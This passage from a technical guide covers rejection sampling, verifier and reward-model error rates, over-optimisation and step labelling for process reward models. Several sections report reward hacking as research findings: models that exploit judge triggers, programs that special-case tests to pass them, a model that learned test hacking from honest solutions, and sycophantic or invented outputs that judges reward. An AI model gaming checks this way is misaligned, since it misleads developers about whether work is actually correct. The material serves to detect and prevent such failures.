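Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The term for completion i counts the sets in which it has the highest score. If N is 4, n is 2 and the sorted completions are right, wrong, right and wrong, the accuracy is (3 + 1)/6, or 67 per cent. A perfect scorer would reach 83 per cent, because one of the six pairs contains no correct completion. Random choice would give 50 per cent, so the ORM achieves half of the possible gain over random choice.

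Evaluating the formula for every n up to N takes almost no compute, so the developer can plot the whole curve from one pool of completions. V-STaR's curve flattened at about 16 completions, and the first ORM's curve began to fall after 400. If a new ORM's curve peaks before the planned n, the developer should draw fewer completions per prompt and use the saved compute for more prompts.

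## Detecting when selected data are worse than their scores

A scorer that makes few mistakes on a test set can still select many wrong completions for a training set. The number depends on the prompts as well as the scorer.

### Few errors, many wrong examples

Suppose a scorer accepts 98 per cent of correct completions and 5 per cent of wrong ones. On a prompt with a pass rate of 80 per cent, 1,000 completions include 800 correct ones and 200 wrong ones. The scorer accepts 784 of the correct ones and 10 of the wrong ones, so the kept set is about 99 per cent correct. At a pass rate of 5 per cent, the 1,000 completions include 50 correct ones and 950 wrong ones. The scorer accepts 49 of the correct ones and about 47 of the wrong ones, so the kept set is about 51 per cent correct.

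In general, if p is the pass rate and the scorer accepts a share t of correct completions and a share f of wrong ones, the purity of the kept set is pt / [pt + (1 − p)f]. Selection multiplies the odds that a completion is correct by t/f, which is 19.6 here.

| Pass rate | 80% | 50% | 20% | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purity of the kept set | 99% | 95% | 83% | 51% | 17% |

An average over the whole dataset hides the problem. With equal numbers of prompts at pass rates of 90, 50 and 5 per cent and 32 completions for each, 95 per cent of the kept completions are correct, because most of them come from the easy prompts. Keeping the same number of accepted completions for every prompt removes the bias towards easy prompts but lowers the correct share to 82 per cent. If the policy can never solve a prompt, this scorer still has an 81 per cent chance of accepting at least one wrong completion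 in 32 draws, and a rule that samples until it has four accepted completions will collect four wrong ones.

To check whether selected data are worse than their scores, a person, or a checker much more reliable than the scorer, grades a random sample of the kept completions. The sample should be split into groups by how often the scorer accepts completions for the same prompt, with many taken from prompts where it rarely accepts one. If 60 audited completions from one group contain no errors, the true error rate in that group is below 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

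The simplest remedy is to drop prompts whose acceptance rate is close to the scorer's false-positive rate. This takes many draws per prompt, because in this example the scorer accepts 5 per cent of completions on an unsolvable prompt and 10 per cent on a prompt with a pass rate of 5 per cent. Another remedy is to add a second scorer, which would raise purity on the hard prompt from 51 to 95 per cent if it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently. But language models used as judges tend to make the same mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites a panel of nine leading models whose verdicts carried only about as much information as two independent votes.

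### Measured error rates

Rule-based checkers for mathematics mostly err by rejecting correct answers, for example because "1/2" and "0.5" are different strings. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, at least 99 per cent of the answers these checkers accepted were correct, but they recognised only 86 to 93 per cent of correct answers on average. On general science questions, they recognised 35 to 58 per cent. Language models prompted to judge answers tend to err by accepting wrong ones.

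The next table uses error rates from the review. The last two columns apply the purity formula.

| Scorer | Accepts correct | Accepts wrong | Purity, pass rate 80% | Purity, pass rate 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker on MATH-500 | 89.6% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Language model judge on MATH-500 | 83.8% | 33.6% | 91% | 12% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a mathematics reward model | 60.8% | 2.0% | 99% | 62% |

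The reward model's rates come from a test with artificially corrupted wrong answers, so it could make mistakes more often on a policy's real output. It is still a far better filter than the judge for building training data. It rejects two fifths of the correct completions, but that only wastes the tokens used to generate them, which does less harm than training the policy on wrong completions.

Rejecting too many correct answers still does harm, because it removes whole types of answer from the training set. *General-Reasoner* (2025) took 50,000 answers that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct. A rule-based checker agreed on 22.2 per cent of them, and a model trained to compare answers agreed on 78.7 per cent. The gap between the two checkers was widest for lists and free text. Gemini also makes mistakes, so these figures don't give exact error rates.

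A checker's settings matter as much as the choice of checker. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 per cent of the same set of rewritten but mathematically identical answers. The audit also found a checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more. False rejections typically show up as prompts on which most completions agree on an answer that the checker marks wrong. Reading a few dozen of these cases usually shows whether the checker, the answer key or the policy is at fault.

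A common remedy is to have a language model recheck only the answers that the rule-based verifier rejects, as *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) does. Gupta and Joshi report that this raised accuracy after reinforcement learning by 2.3 points and training time by 25.7 per cent. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) finds that a strong model-based verifier matters most when answers are hard to check.

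In rejection sampling, the benefit of having a model re-examine a rule-based checker's rejections depends on the pass rate. If the checker is the one in the table and the model has the error rates of the opening example, the model recovers about eight correct completions for every wrong one it accepts at a pass rate of 80 per cent. At 5 per cent, it accepts about nine wrong completions for every correct one, because nearly everything the checker rejected was wrong. Developers should therefore use the second check only on easier prompts.

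Software tests often accept wrong programs. The original tests for MBPP accepted 15.3 per cent of one model's programs that a larger set of tests rejected, although inspection showed that only about half of these were actually wrong. In an audit of SWE-bench Verified, an attacker that made repeated attempts found a known-incorrect fix that passed the tests on 28.5 per cent of the sampled tasks. Having a language model repair the tests can make them reject correct programs instead. In the same audit, 61.9 per cent of the tests the model wrote were defective and rejected the reference solution.

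All these rates come from fixed sets of completions and can change as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that, without reference answers, caught 68 per cent of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17 per cent of a strong model's. The developer therefore needs to repeat the audit on each round's completions.

### Errors that repeat

Suppose training reproduces the kept set exactly, and the scorer from the opening example is used for several rounds on a prompt with a 5 per cent pass rate. The outcome depends on whether the scorer's mistakes are random. In the second row below, all the mistakes fall on one shortcut, which the scorer always accepts and which makes up 4.75 per cent of the policy's completions in the first round.

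| Purity of the kept set | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 51% | 95% | 99.7% |
| Always accepts one shortcut | 51% | 50% | 50% |

When the scorer's mistakes are random, a kept set that is only half correct is still much more accurate than the output of a policy that is right one time in 20, and the next round removes most of the remaining errors. With the shortcut, the scorer accepts almost everything from the second round on, even though half of the output is wrong. A high acceptance rate is therefore a warning sign if the share of kept samples that an audit finds correct has not risen to match.

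Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude that in reinforcement learning the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. In one experiment they review, flipping the rewards for 40 per cent of the questions lowered a Qwen model's final accuracy on MATH-500 only from 75.9 to 72.0 per cent, although a Llama model collapsed when 30 per cent were flipped. In another, a checker that wrongly accepted completions containing the word "python" cut accuracy from 85.6 to 0.6 per cent. When the checker made a similar mistake only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

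Language model judges have triggers of this kind even when nobody planted them. A single symbol or a stock opening phrase raised the average false-positive rate to 80.6 per cent for Llama-3-70B and 14.6 per cent for GPT-4o. In one training run against such a judge, 94 per cent of the model's outputs eventually consisted only of "Thought Process:". Before the first round, a developer can test scorers on empty answers, stock phrases and correct-looking answers to the wrong question, and discard any that accept them.

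Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that it is impossible to determine from training logs alone whether a verifier has accepted wrong completions. If the verifier gives the same verdicts whether all the accepted completions are correct or some are wrong, training produces the same prompts, completions, rewards and gradients in both cases, so any alarm based on those records must go off equally often in both. People do notice an output that consists of "Thought Process:", but only because they know what a correct answer looks like. The proof is a strong argument for audits with true labels.

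Moya and colleagues also explain how a shortcut can spread. Exact rejection sampling keeps the ratio of shortcuts to correct completions nearly constant on each prompt, as in the table, but a neural network shares its weights across prompts, so an update can change that ratio. In their analysis of idealised reinforcement learning, shortcuts contribute to weight updates in proportion to their share of accepted completions. That share grows further if the weight change that separates correct completions from rejected ones also favours shortcuts over correct completions, and it can shrink if the change favours correct completions strongly enough.

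Simple statistics may miss the shift. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a model to explain decisions by citing the features behind them, using a weakened verifier that checked only whether the cited features were sufficient. The model learned to cite eight features when three determined the decision. Citing that many makes almost any explanation sufficient. Its explanations stayed an unremarkable length, so a word count would not have revealed the extra features.

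Benchmark results can improve even when the labels are bad. In an experiment Gupta and Joshi discuss, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The gain from random rewards did not carry over to other model families, and one disputed explanation is that the model had seen the test problems in pretraining. Researchers can guard against mistaking such a gain for evidence of good labels by including a control trained on randomly selected data and using a test newer than the model.

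### Over-optimisation

When a learned scorer gives graded scores, the completion with the highest score is also the one most likely to be overrated. This is the winner's curse from auction theory. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and independent noise, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 16 completions then scores about 2.5 points above the mean on average, but half of that gain is noise, and its true quality is only about 1.25 points above the mean.

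Noise of this kind makes the gain smaller than it looks, but it never makes quality fall as n grows. Quality falls only when the scorer is systematically wrong about some unusual completions and n is large enough for them to be sampled and selected.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements. Human judgments would have been too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the truth. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of them. They then selected completions with the proxies and measured true quality with the large model. For best-of-n, the gain in true quality followed

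R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. They fitted the formula to data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. The next table uses the standard formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n and an assumed peak at n = 16.

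| n | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 | 256 | about 4,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the peak gain | 83% | 96% | 100% | 90% | 67% | 0% |

The curve is flat near its peak, so a developer who draws half the ideal number of completions loses 4 per cent of the gain and saves half the compute. A smaller n is safer when the peak is uncertain.

Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies and more comparisons reduced over-optimisation, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from selection but over-optimised by about the same amount. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall in methods such as DPO that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

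*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) accounts for the reward model's training data. It derives a limit on the true gain that grows with √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. The smaller of ln M and K sets the limit, so stronger selection or more comparisons help only if they raise the smaller term.

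The formula was tested with up to 300,000 comparisons and 8,192 completions per prompt, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth. The peak gain closely followed √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, ln M fit almost as well, so the exact shape is uncertain, but both forms imply steeply diminishing returns. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by only 40 per cent.

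### Finding the peak and pushing it back

The direct test, as for an ORM, is to plot best-of-n accuracy on held-out prompts against n. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents HedgeTune, which finds the best n using completions that have both learned and true scores. It relies on a theorem that, as n grows, true quality under best-of-n either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once.

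The theorem is stated for any bounded measure of true quality, which is too broad. Suppose the correct completions for a prompt occupy two bands in the scorer's ranking, from the 30th to the 50th percentile and from the 95th to the 97th. Best-of-n accuracy is then 22 per cent at n = 1, 11 per cent at n = 5, 19 per cent at n = 20 and 14 per cent at n = 50, so the curve changes direction twice. Real scorers may rarely behave this way, but plotting the whole curve up to the planned n is safer than stopping at the first fall.

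*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proves that a well-chosen n is enough for best-of-n to achieve the best possible win rate if the reward model usually ranks two typical completions correctly. Best-of-n can still fail if n is too large, so the paper also gives a regularised version whose guarantee does not weaken as n grows.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, lower the scores of unusual completions. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical completions. The network predicts poorly on other kinds of completions, so its error measures how far a completion is from the typical ones. The new score is the reward minus a multiple of this error. They tested it on up to 512 completions per prompt from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

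| Selection by | GSM8K, best n | GSM8K, n = 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, best n | BIG-Bench Hard, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% | 71.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6% | 81.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% | 80.3% | 22.9% | 22.1% |

The penalty prevents most of the decline on GSM8K, whose training problems supplied the typical completions. But the penalty alone, which picks the most typical completion, beats the reward model alone on both tests. On the harder test it also beats the combination, so adding the reward model made the results worse there. The penalty might help less with a better reward model. In rejection sampling, selecting the most typical completions also has the drawback of producing a training set with little variety.

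### Labelling what the scorer overrates

Developers can also correct a scorer with true labels before selection starts. They often label a random sample of the model's output, but such a sample seldom includes the rare completions that the scorer overrates, and training then makes those completions common. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method for choosing more useful completions to label.

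Envelope sampling starts from the model that optimising against the current judge would produce, which often generates the completions that the judge overrates. It draws from this model with extra weight on less probable outputs, in case the judge overrates several kinds of completion to different degrees. Experts label the sample, and the developer corrects the judge before starting the real training. The theory assumes that the judge is already fairly close to the truth, which a developer usually cannot check.

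In one experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctor–patient conversations. The judge rewarded complete notes, and invented blood pressures and heart rates make a note look complete. The researchers labelled eight notes, had a language model use them to revise the judge's instructions, and trained the note-writing model with DPO.

| | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality (0 to 1) |
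|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Judge revised with ordinary samples | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Judge revised with envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Envelope sampling prevented the damage, but the notes were hardly better than before training. Also, the quality ratings came from GPT-5.6 Terra instead of physicians.

A second experiment shows that it matters which samples are labelled. A model answered trivia questions after the user had stated a wrong belief, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The model was wrong on 3.1 per cent of the questions, and optimising against the uncorrected judge would have raised this to 37.7 per cent. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on ordinary samples still left the error rate above 33 per cent, whereas using the same number of labels on envelope samples brought it down to 2.1 per cent. The researchers could calculate the optimised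 model exactly because each question had only two possible answers, which is impossible for ordinary text.

Envelope sampling is used to choose which completions to label, not to select training data. A developer doing rejection sampling can approximate the published method without training another model by drawing a large pool of completions and labelling some of those with the highest scores. The labels then cover the kind of completions that selection is likely to keep.

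### Right answers for bad reasons

A checker that compares final answers can be perfectly accurate and still keep bad training examples, most simply when the model guesses correctly. Suppose a model can solve 10 per cent of a set of four-option multiple-choice questions and guesses at random on the rest. It gets 32.5 per cent right on average, and 69 per cent of the completions that pass the filter are guesses with some reasoning attached. With true-or-false questions, 82 per cent are guesses.

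On multiple-choice questions, a pass rate close to chance suggests that the model is guessing. A developer can test for this by removing the options and asking for the answer itself, or by shuffling the options and checking whether the model still chooses the same answer. The developer can fix the problem by making the same changes to the questions, and can also leave out questions whose pass rate is near chance.

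Flawed reasoning on questions with open answers is harder to find. Wrong steps may cancel out, or the model may recall the answer and write reasoning to fit it. Uesato and colleagues measured how often correct answers rest on wrong steps, and their results can help a developer decide whether to use a process reward model. Without one, a developer can change the numbers in a problem and check whether the same method still gives the right answer. In the cookie problem, adding four and two gives the correct answer, 6. With five batches instead of four, the same method gives 7, but the correct answer is 7.5.

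Models can take shortcuts on some tasks because the checker examines only part of what the developer wants. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark in which models must find a general rule, but the checker tests only whether the rule predicts the right labels. On up to 74 per cent of hard tasks, one model listed the labels without finding a rule. When a stricter check closed this loophole, the checker's reward stayed close to true performance.

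Programs can pass tests without solving the task, by returning the expected outputs for the specific test inputs. Hidden tests with new inputs catch this. Weak tests do not always lead to exploitation. In one training run on MBPP, they inflated the reward, but the share of wrong programs that passed did not grow over 800 steps, and accuracy on new tasks was unaffected. Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the errors.

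Even a few exploits in the selected data can harm a model that later undergoes reinforcement learning. In one experiment in the review, researchers fine-tuned six models on data in which only 1.2 per cent of completions contained an exploit. Two of the six began exploiting the tests within 100 steps of later reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Filtering the data by true correctness prevented this.

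### Hacks learned from honest solutions

Removing every exploit from the training data may not stop a model from learning to exploit tests. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o-mini only on honest solutions, and this made it exploit tests more often.

Each task was a programming problem with several tests shown in the prompt, one of which was wrong. A correct program would fail the wrong test, so the only way to pass them all was to write a special case for it, which the researchers counted as a hack. They first generated solutions with an added instruction to pass the tests even if that required special cases, and 28 per cent of these solutions were hacks.

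The researchers drew ten completions per problem to find honest ones, then used a language model to filter out remaining hacks. Azarbal also read many of the solutions and removed two or three hacks that the filter had missed. The final training set had 146 examples. Before training, they deleted the prompts' instruction to pass the tests but left the completions unchanged.

On new problems of the same kind, the trained model hacked significantly more often than the original. A second model, trained on honest solutions with the instruction still in the prompt, hacked less. The difference must come from the mismatch between the sampling and training prompts.

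The likely cause is the reasoning that precedes the code. Half of the honest completions mentioned the tests, 32 per cent stated an intention to pass them, and 20 per cent noted that one of them was wrong. The instruction prompts such reasoning, so a model trained on these completions without the instruction learns to think about passing the tests unprompted, which sometimes leads it to hack on new problems.

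When the researchers trained other models on the same data, the hack rate rose for GPT-4o. It fell for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, but the drop was smaller than when the instruction stayed in the prompt. The effect therefore does not depend entirely on a model learning from its own output. The researchers did not train on the code alone, which would have shown more directly whether the reasoning was responsible. Their evidence comes from one small programming dataset and a multiple-choice version of it, and they think the mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models exploit tests today.

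The result is still a practical warning for rejection sampling, because researchers often change the prompt between sampling and training, as STaR does with its hints. Filtering on outcomes controls the model's final behavior in the training examples, but not what the model learns to consider before it gets there.

A developer who changes the prompt between sampling and training should therefore measure unwanted behaviour on new tasks before and after training, and search the kept reasoning for traces of the deleted instruction. The safest remedy is to train with the prompt used for sampling. In later work, Azarbal and co-authors used the same effect to carry good behaviour over. They generated completions under prompts that discourage misbehaviour and trained on them under prompts that tolerate it more.

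### Loss of variety over repeated rounds

Repeated selection can also leave a dataset correct but narrow. Keeping every correct completion would in theory preserve the proportions of different solutions, but in practice each round keeps only a few completions per prompt. If a method accounts for 5 per cent of a model's correct solutions and the developer keeps ten correct solutions at random, there is a 60 per cent chance that none of the ten uses it.

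Suppose the model copies its training data exactly, and let V be the chance that two correct completions for a prompt use different methods. Each round that keeps N random correct completions per prompt reduces V, on average, to (1 − 1/N) times its previous value. After three rounds, V averages 73 per cent of its original value with N = 10, 42 per cent with N = 4 and zero with N = 1. Real models also learn from other prompts, so the loss should usually be smaller, but sampling at a low temperature makes it larger.

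Average accuracy can rise while this happens. A better measure is pass@k, the usual name for coverage with k attempts. If c of the N completions for a prompt are correct, the estimate is 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k), averaged over prompts. Suppose a model solves each of ten problems 40 per cent of the time, and after several rounds it always solves six of them and never solves the other four. Its pass@1 has risen from 40 to 60 per cent, but its pass@8 has fallen from 98 to 60 per cent. Rejection sampling cannot recover the four lost problems because they will yield no correct completions in the next round.

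Gupta and Joshi report both patterns in reinforcement learning. Training with wrong reference answers taken from a model's own mistakes lowered pass@k below the original model's for every k above 1. In a study of models trained on their own majority answers, the models lost 21.6 per cent of problems and newly learned only 0.7 per cent, yet pass@1 stayed flat or rose, which concealed the losses. Those models had no answer key, so training with a reliable checker should do better.

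The comparison should use new problems, with the same temperature and k for both models, and count the problems that each model solves and the other does not. It also needs answers that are hard to guess. With four options, 16 random guesses include the right one 99 per cent of the time, so pass@16 would tell us almost nothing about the difference between the models.

Mixing in data from outside the loop limits how far a solution method's share of the training data can fall. If 20 per cent of each round's examples come from the original model, a method that accounted for 5 per cent of that model's correct solutions will make up at least 1 per cent of the examples on average. Human solutions, completions from other models and examples from earlier rounds can also serve this purpose.

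Restarting from the base model undoes overfitting, but it does not restore variety if the latest policy generated all the new data, as Meta found when Llama 2 became worse at rhyming. If pass@k is falling, a developer should therefore change the data first, by keeping more distinct solutions per prompt and retaining examples from earlier rounds. If accuracy on new kinds of problems is also falling, the developer should restart from the base model as well.

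## Training a process reward model and getting step labels

Developers train a process reward model (PRM) on labels for individual reasoning steps, so it can reject the cookie solution "4 + 2 = 6" even though a checker that compares final answers accepts it. Training a PRM takes little more work than training an ORM, and most of the work is in getting the step labels.

### Steps, labels and the loss

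Developers usually split a completion into steps at line breaks. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, OpenAI sampled step-by-step solutions, kept those with correct answers, and fine-tuned its generator on them for one epoch. This small round of rejection sampling was meant only to teach the generator to put each step on its own line. Very short steps require many more labels, but a step with two calculations gets one label for both.

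OpenAI's annotators marked each step positive, negative or neutral. A positive step is correct and reasonable, a negative step is incorrect or unreasonable, and a neutral step is ambiguous, such as a valid step that is subtly misleading or doesn't help solve the problem. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) found little difference between training on three classes and two, and most later work uses two.

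It is less clear how to label the steps after a mistake. Uesato and colleagues counted them as incorrect, but OpenAI's annotators stopped at the first mistake. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) also defines the label as the position of the first mistake, on the grounds that correctness becomes ambiguous after it.

Let yᵢ be the label of step i, rᵢ the PRM's predicted probability that the step is correct, and K the number of labelled steps. The usual loss is binary cross-entropy, summed over steps:

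L(PRM) = −Σ [yᵢ ln rᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − rᵢ)], for i from 1 to K

In the code that Lambert reproduces, each step's label is on the separator token that ends the step, and the loss ignores all other tokens. In the cookie solution that multiplies 8 by 10 instead of 12, the first step is correct and the second is wrong, so their labels are 1 and 0. If a PRM scores these steps 0.97 and 0.05, the loss is 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.08. An ORM's target would be 0 at both places, so a prediction of 0.97 after the first step would alone add 3.5 to the loss.

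### A correct step and a promising step

A step label can mean that the step is correct, or that continuing from it is likely to lead to a correct final answer. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng et al., 2025) reserves the name PRM for a model that predicts correctness and calls a model that predicts future success a value model. Many published "PRMs" are value models by this definition.

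The two meanings differ because the chance of success depends on which model finishes the solution. "8 × 12 = 96" is correct whichever model continues from it. If a weak model then gets the division wrong nine times out of ten, the step's chance of success is 10 per cent. A strong model might succeed 95 per cent of the time from the same step, and might also notice and correct a wrong step.

### From step scores to one score

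A developer has to combine the step scores into a single score to rank whole completions. *Let's Verify Step by Step* multiplies them, which gives the probability that every step is correct if each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier steps are. The product falls as solutions get longer, so ten steps scored at 0.95 give 0.60 and thirty give 0.21. Wang, Li and colleagues use the lowest step score, which has no built-in penalty for length. A developer can also use only the last step's score.

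The best rule depends on what the labels meant. Here are invented scores for two completions:

| | Step scores | Product | Minimum | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion 1 | 0.30, 0.50, 0.80, 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| Completion 2 | 0.60, 0.60, 0.50, 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

If the scores are chances of eventual success, completion 1 started badly but is now almost certainly right, and the last score already reflects the earlier steps. Ranking by the minimum score would wrongly favour completion 2. If the scores are probabilities that each step is correct, completion 1 has a first step that is probably wrong, and a sound last step does not fix it.

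Experiments by Zhang, Zheng and colleagues fit this reasoning. The last step's score worked best for PRMs trained on estimated chances of success, while the product and minimum worked better for PRMs trained on judgments of correctness by people or by another model. They also found that for four publicly available PRMs, the lowest score fell on the final step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40 per cent of completions, so those models were behaving much like ORMs.

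### Labels from people

Human annotators can judge correctness directly, but their time is expensive. When OpenAI collected PRM800K, its public set of 800,000 step labels, it therefore picked solutions that its current PRM scored highly but that had wrong final answers. Each of these almost certainly contained a mistake that the PRM had missed.

To measure the benefit of selecting which solutions to label, OpenAI used its largest PRM in place of annotators and trained smaller PRMs on its labels. Another model selected the solutions. Four fifths were the ones it found most convincing among those with wrong answers, and the rest were the most convincing of those that remained. This made labelling about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing solutions at random. Retraining the selecting model between batches should have helped further, but it made the process unstable, and OpenAI could not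 find out why.

Labeling steps only up to the first mistake also limits the work. Without an answer key, a person judging whether a solution is right has to look for its first mistake anyway, so labeling the steps takes little more work than labeling the outcome. The difference is large when a program can check the final answer.

Human labels are also specific to the model that wrote the labeled solutions, which for PRM800K was a version of GPT-4. On MATH, Wang, Li and colleagues selected solutions better with a reward model trained on their own automatic labels than with one trained on PRM800K. They attribute this partly to the mismatch between GPT-4's solutions and those of their own models, and partly to having four times as much data.

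### Labels from Monte Carlo rollouts

Wang, Li and colleagues replaced annotators with repeated sampling. A model called the completer starts from the end of a step and writes the rest of the solution N times. A checker then compares each final answer with the answer key. These continuations are called rollouts, and estimating a quantity from random samples is called Monte Carlo estimation.

The soft label is the share of continuations that reach the correct answer. The hard label is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise. If three of eight succeed, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1. Wang, Li and colleagues labelled about 170,000 GSM8K and 270,000 MATH solutions with eight continuations per step, and trained on the hard labels.

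Labelling a ten-step solution with eight continuations per step takes 72 extra generations, because the last step needs only an answer check. Each continuation writes only the remaining steps, so if all steps are equally long, the continuations add up to 8 × (9 + 8 + … + 1) = 360 steps, or 36 full solutions. An outcome label for the same solution needs one answer check and no extra generation. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) puts the compute for this kind of step labelling at 38.8 times that of training an ORM.

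A developer who needs only the first error can use even fewer continuations by testing the middle step and then repeatedly halving the remaining range. Ten steps need at most four tests, or 32 continuations at eight per test. This works only if continuations fail once a mistake has occurred, but they often still succeed.

### How rollout labels go wrong

Suppose a solution contains the wrong step "8 × 10 = 80", but one continuation adds, "Wait, a dozen is 12, so there are 96 cookies," and reaches the correct answer, 6. The wrong step then gets the hard label 1. The correct step "8 × 12 = 96" can also get the label 0 if all eight continuations from it make a mistake in the division.

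Sampling more continuations makes the second error less likely but the first more likely. The table assumes that 10 per cent of continuations from a given wrong step repair it and that 20 per cent of those from a given correct step succeed.

| Continuations per step | Chance that the wrong step gets a 1 | Chance that the correct step gets a 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34% | 41% |
| 8 | 57% | 17% |
| 32 | 97% | under 0.1% |

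Soft labels converge as N grows, but in this example they converge to 0.1 for the wrong step and 0.2 for the correct one. A label of 0.2 is a poor target for a model that should score the correct step near 1.

Wang, Li and colleagues checked their labels against their own judgments of 160 steps from GSM8K. With a 70-billion-parameter completer, hard labels were 86 per cent accurate at four continuations per step. Accuracy fell with more continuations, apparently because more wrong steps received a label of 1.

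Later measurements on harder problems found much lower agreement. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard labels with the human labels in PRM800K's test set, using seven Qwen models as completers. The two agreed on only 61 to 67 per cent of steps. Larger models did no better, with the 32-billion-parameter completer reaching 63 per cent and a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model 66 per cent. A stronger completer fails less often after correct steps, but it also reaches the right answer more often after wrong ones.

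Zhang, Zheng and colleagues tested stricter rules by sampling eight continuations per step and raising the number of successes required for a positive label from one to seven. The resulting PRMs got steadily worse as the threshold rose. For their completers, failures after correct steps seem to have been more damaging than successes after incorrect ones.

### Labels from another model

A language model can also judge each step of a solution. This requires no sampled continuations and, if the model is capable enough, no answer key. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues compared this method with rollouts and human labeling. They labeled the same 860,000 solutions using rollouts and a judge model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and took the human labels from PRM800K.

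They tested each PRM on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on error-free ones, so a model cannot score well by always giving the same verdict. They also used each PRM to choose among eight completions and counted how often the chosen one had the correct final answer.

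| Source of labels | Solutions | ProcessBench F1, average | F1 on GSM8K | F1 on Omni-MATH (olympiad level) | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 65.9% |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 64.9% |

Human labels were the best for finding mistakes, even with less than a third of the data. Labels from rollouts worked best on easy problems and did far worse on hard ones, where the models completing the solutions fail more often.

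The best-of-8 column reverses the order, but the differences are small and a simple majority vote beat all three, at 66.2 per cent. Best-of-n accuracy counts only final answers, so a PRM gets no credit for rejecting a correct answer with flawed reasoning, and its score falls if the remaining candidates are wrong. This also explains how Wang, Li and colleagues could find their rollout labels better than human ones. A developer who wants a PRM to remove errors from reasoning traces should therefore test how well it finds wrong steps.

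The reliability of a model judge depends on the kind of step it labels. *PRO-Step* (2026) used a judge to label the steps of a system that searches for documents and answers questions from them. The judge agreed with a human audit of 50 completions on 84 per cent of steps. A second audit compared labels with those of a frontier model, using kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for intermediate reasoning, where the question was whether a passage added useful new information. The low agreement on intermediate reasoning is worrying for mathematics, where nearly every step is of that kind, though whether a step is useful is a vaguer question than whether it is correct.

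Audits of this kind take little enough effort to be practical for any set of step labels. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026) reports that people corrected 46 of 450 labels (10.2 per cent) for a PRM that guides the writing of software tests. The true disagreement may be higher, because annotators who see a proposed label tend to leave it unchanged when they are in doubt.

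### Cleaning the labels

The simplest remedy is to keep only the labels on which two sources agree. *Athena* (2025) samples continuations from a weak completer and a strong one and drops the steps on which their labels differ. The strong completer is more likely to recover from a wrong step, and the weak one is more likely to fail after a correct step, so this filtering removes some errors of both kinds. It significantly improved the labels in a check on 50 problems from PRM800K.

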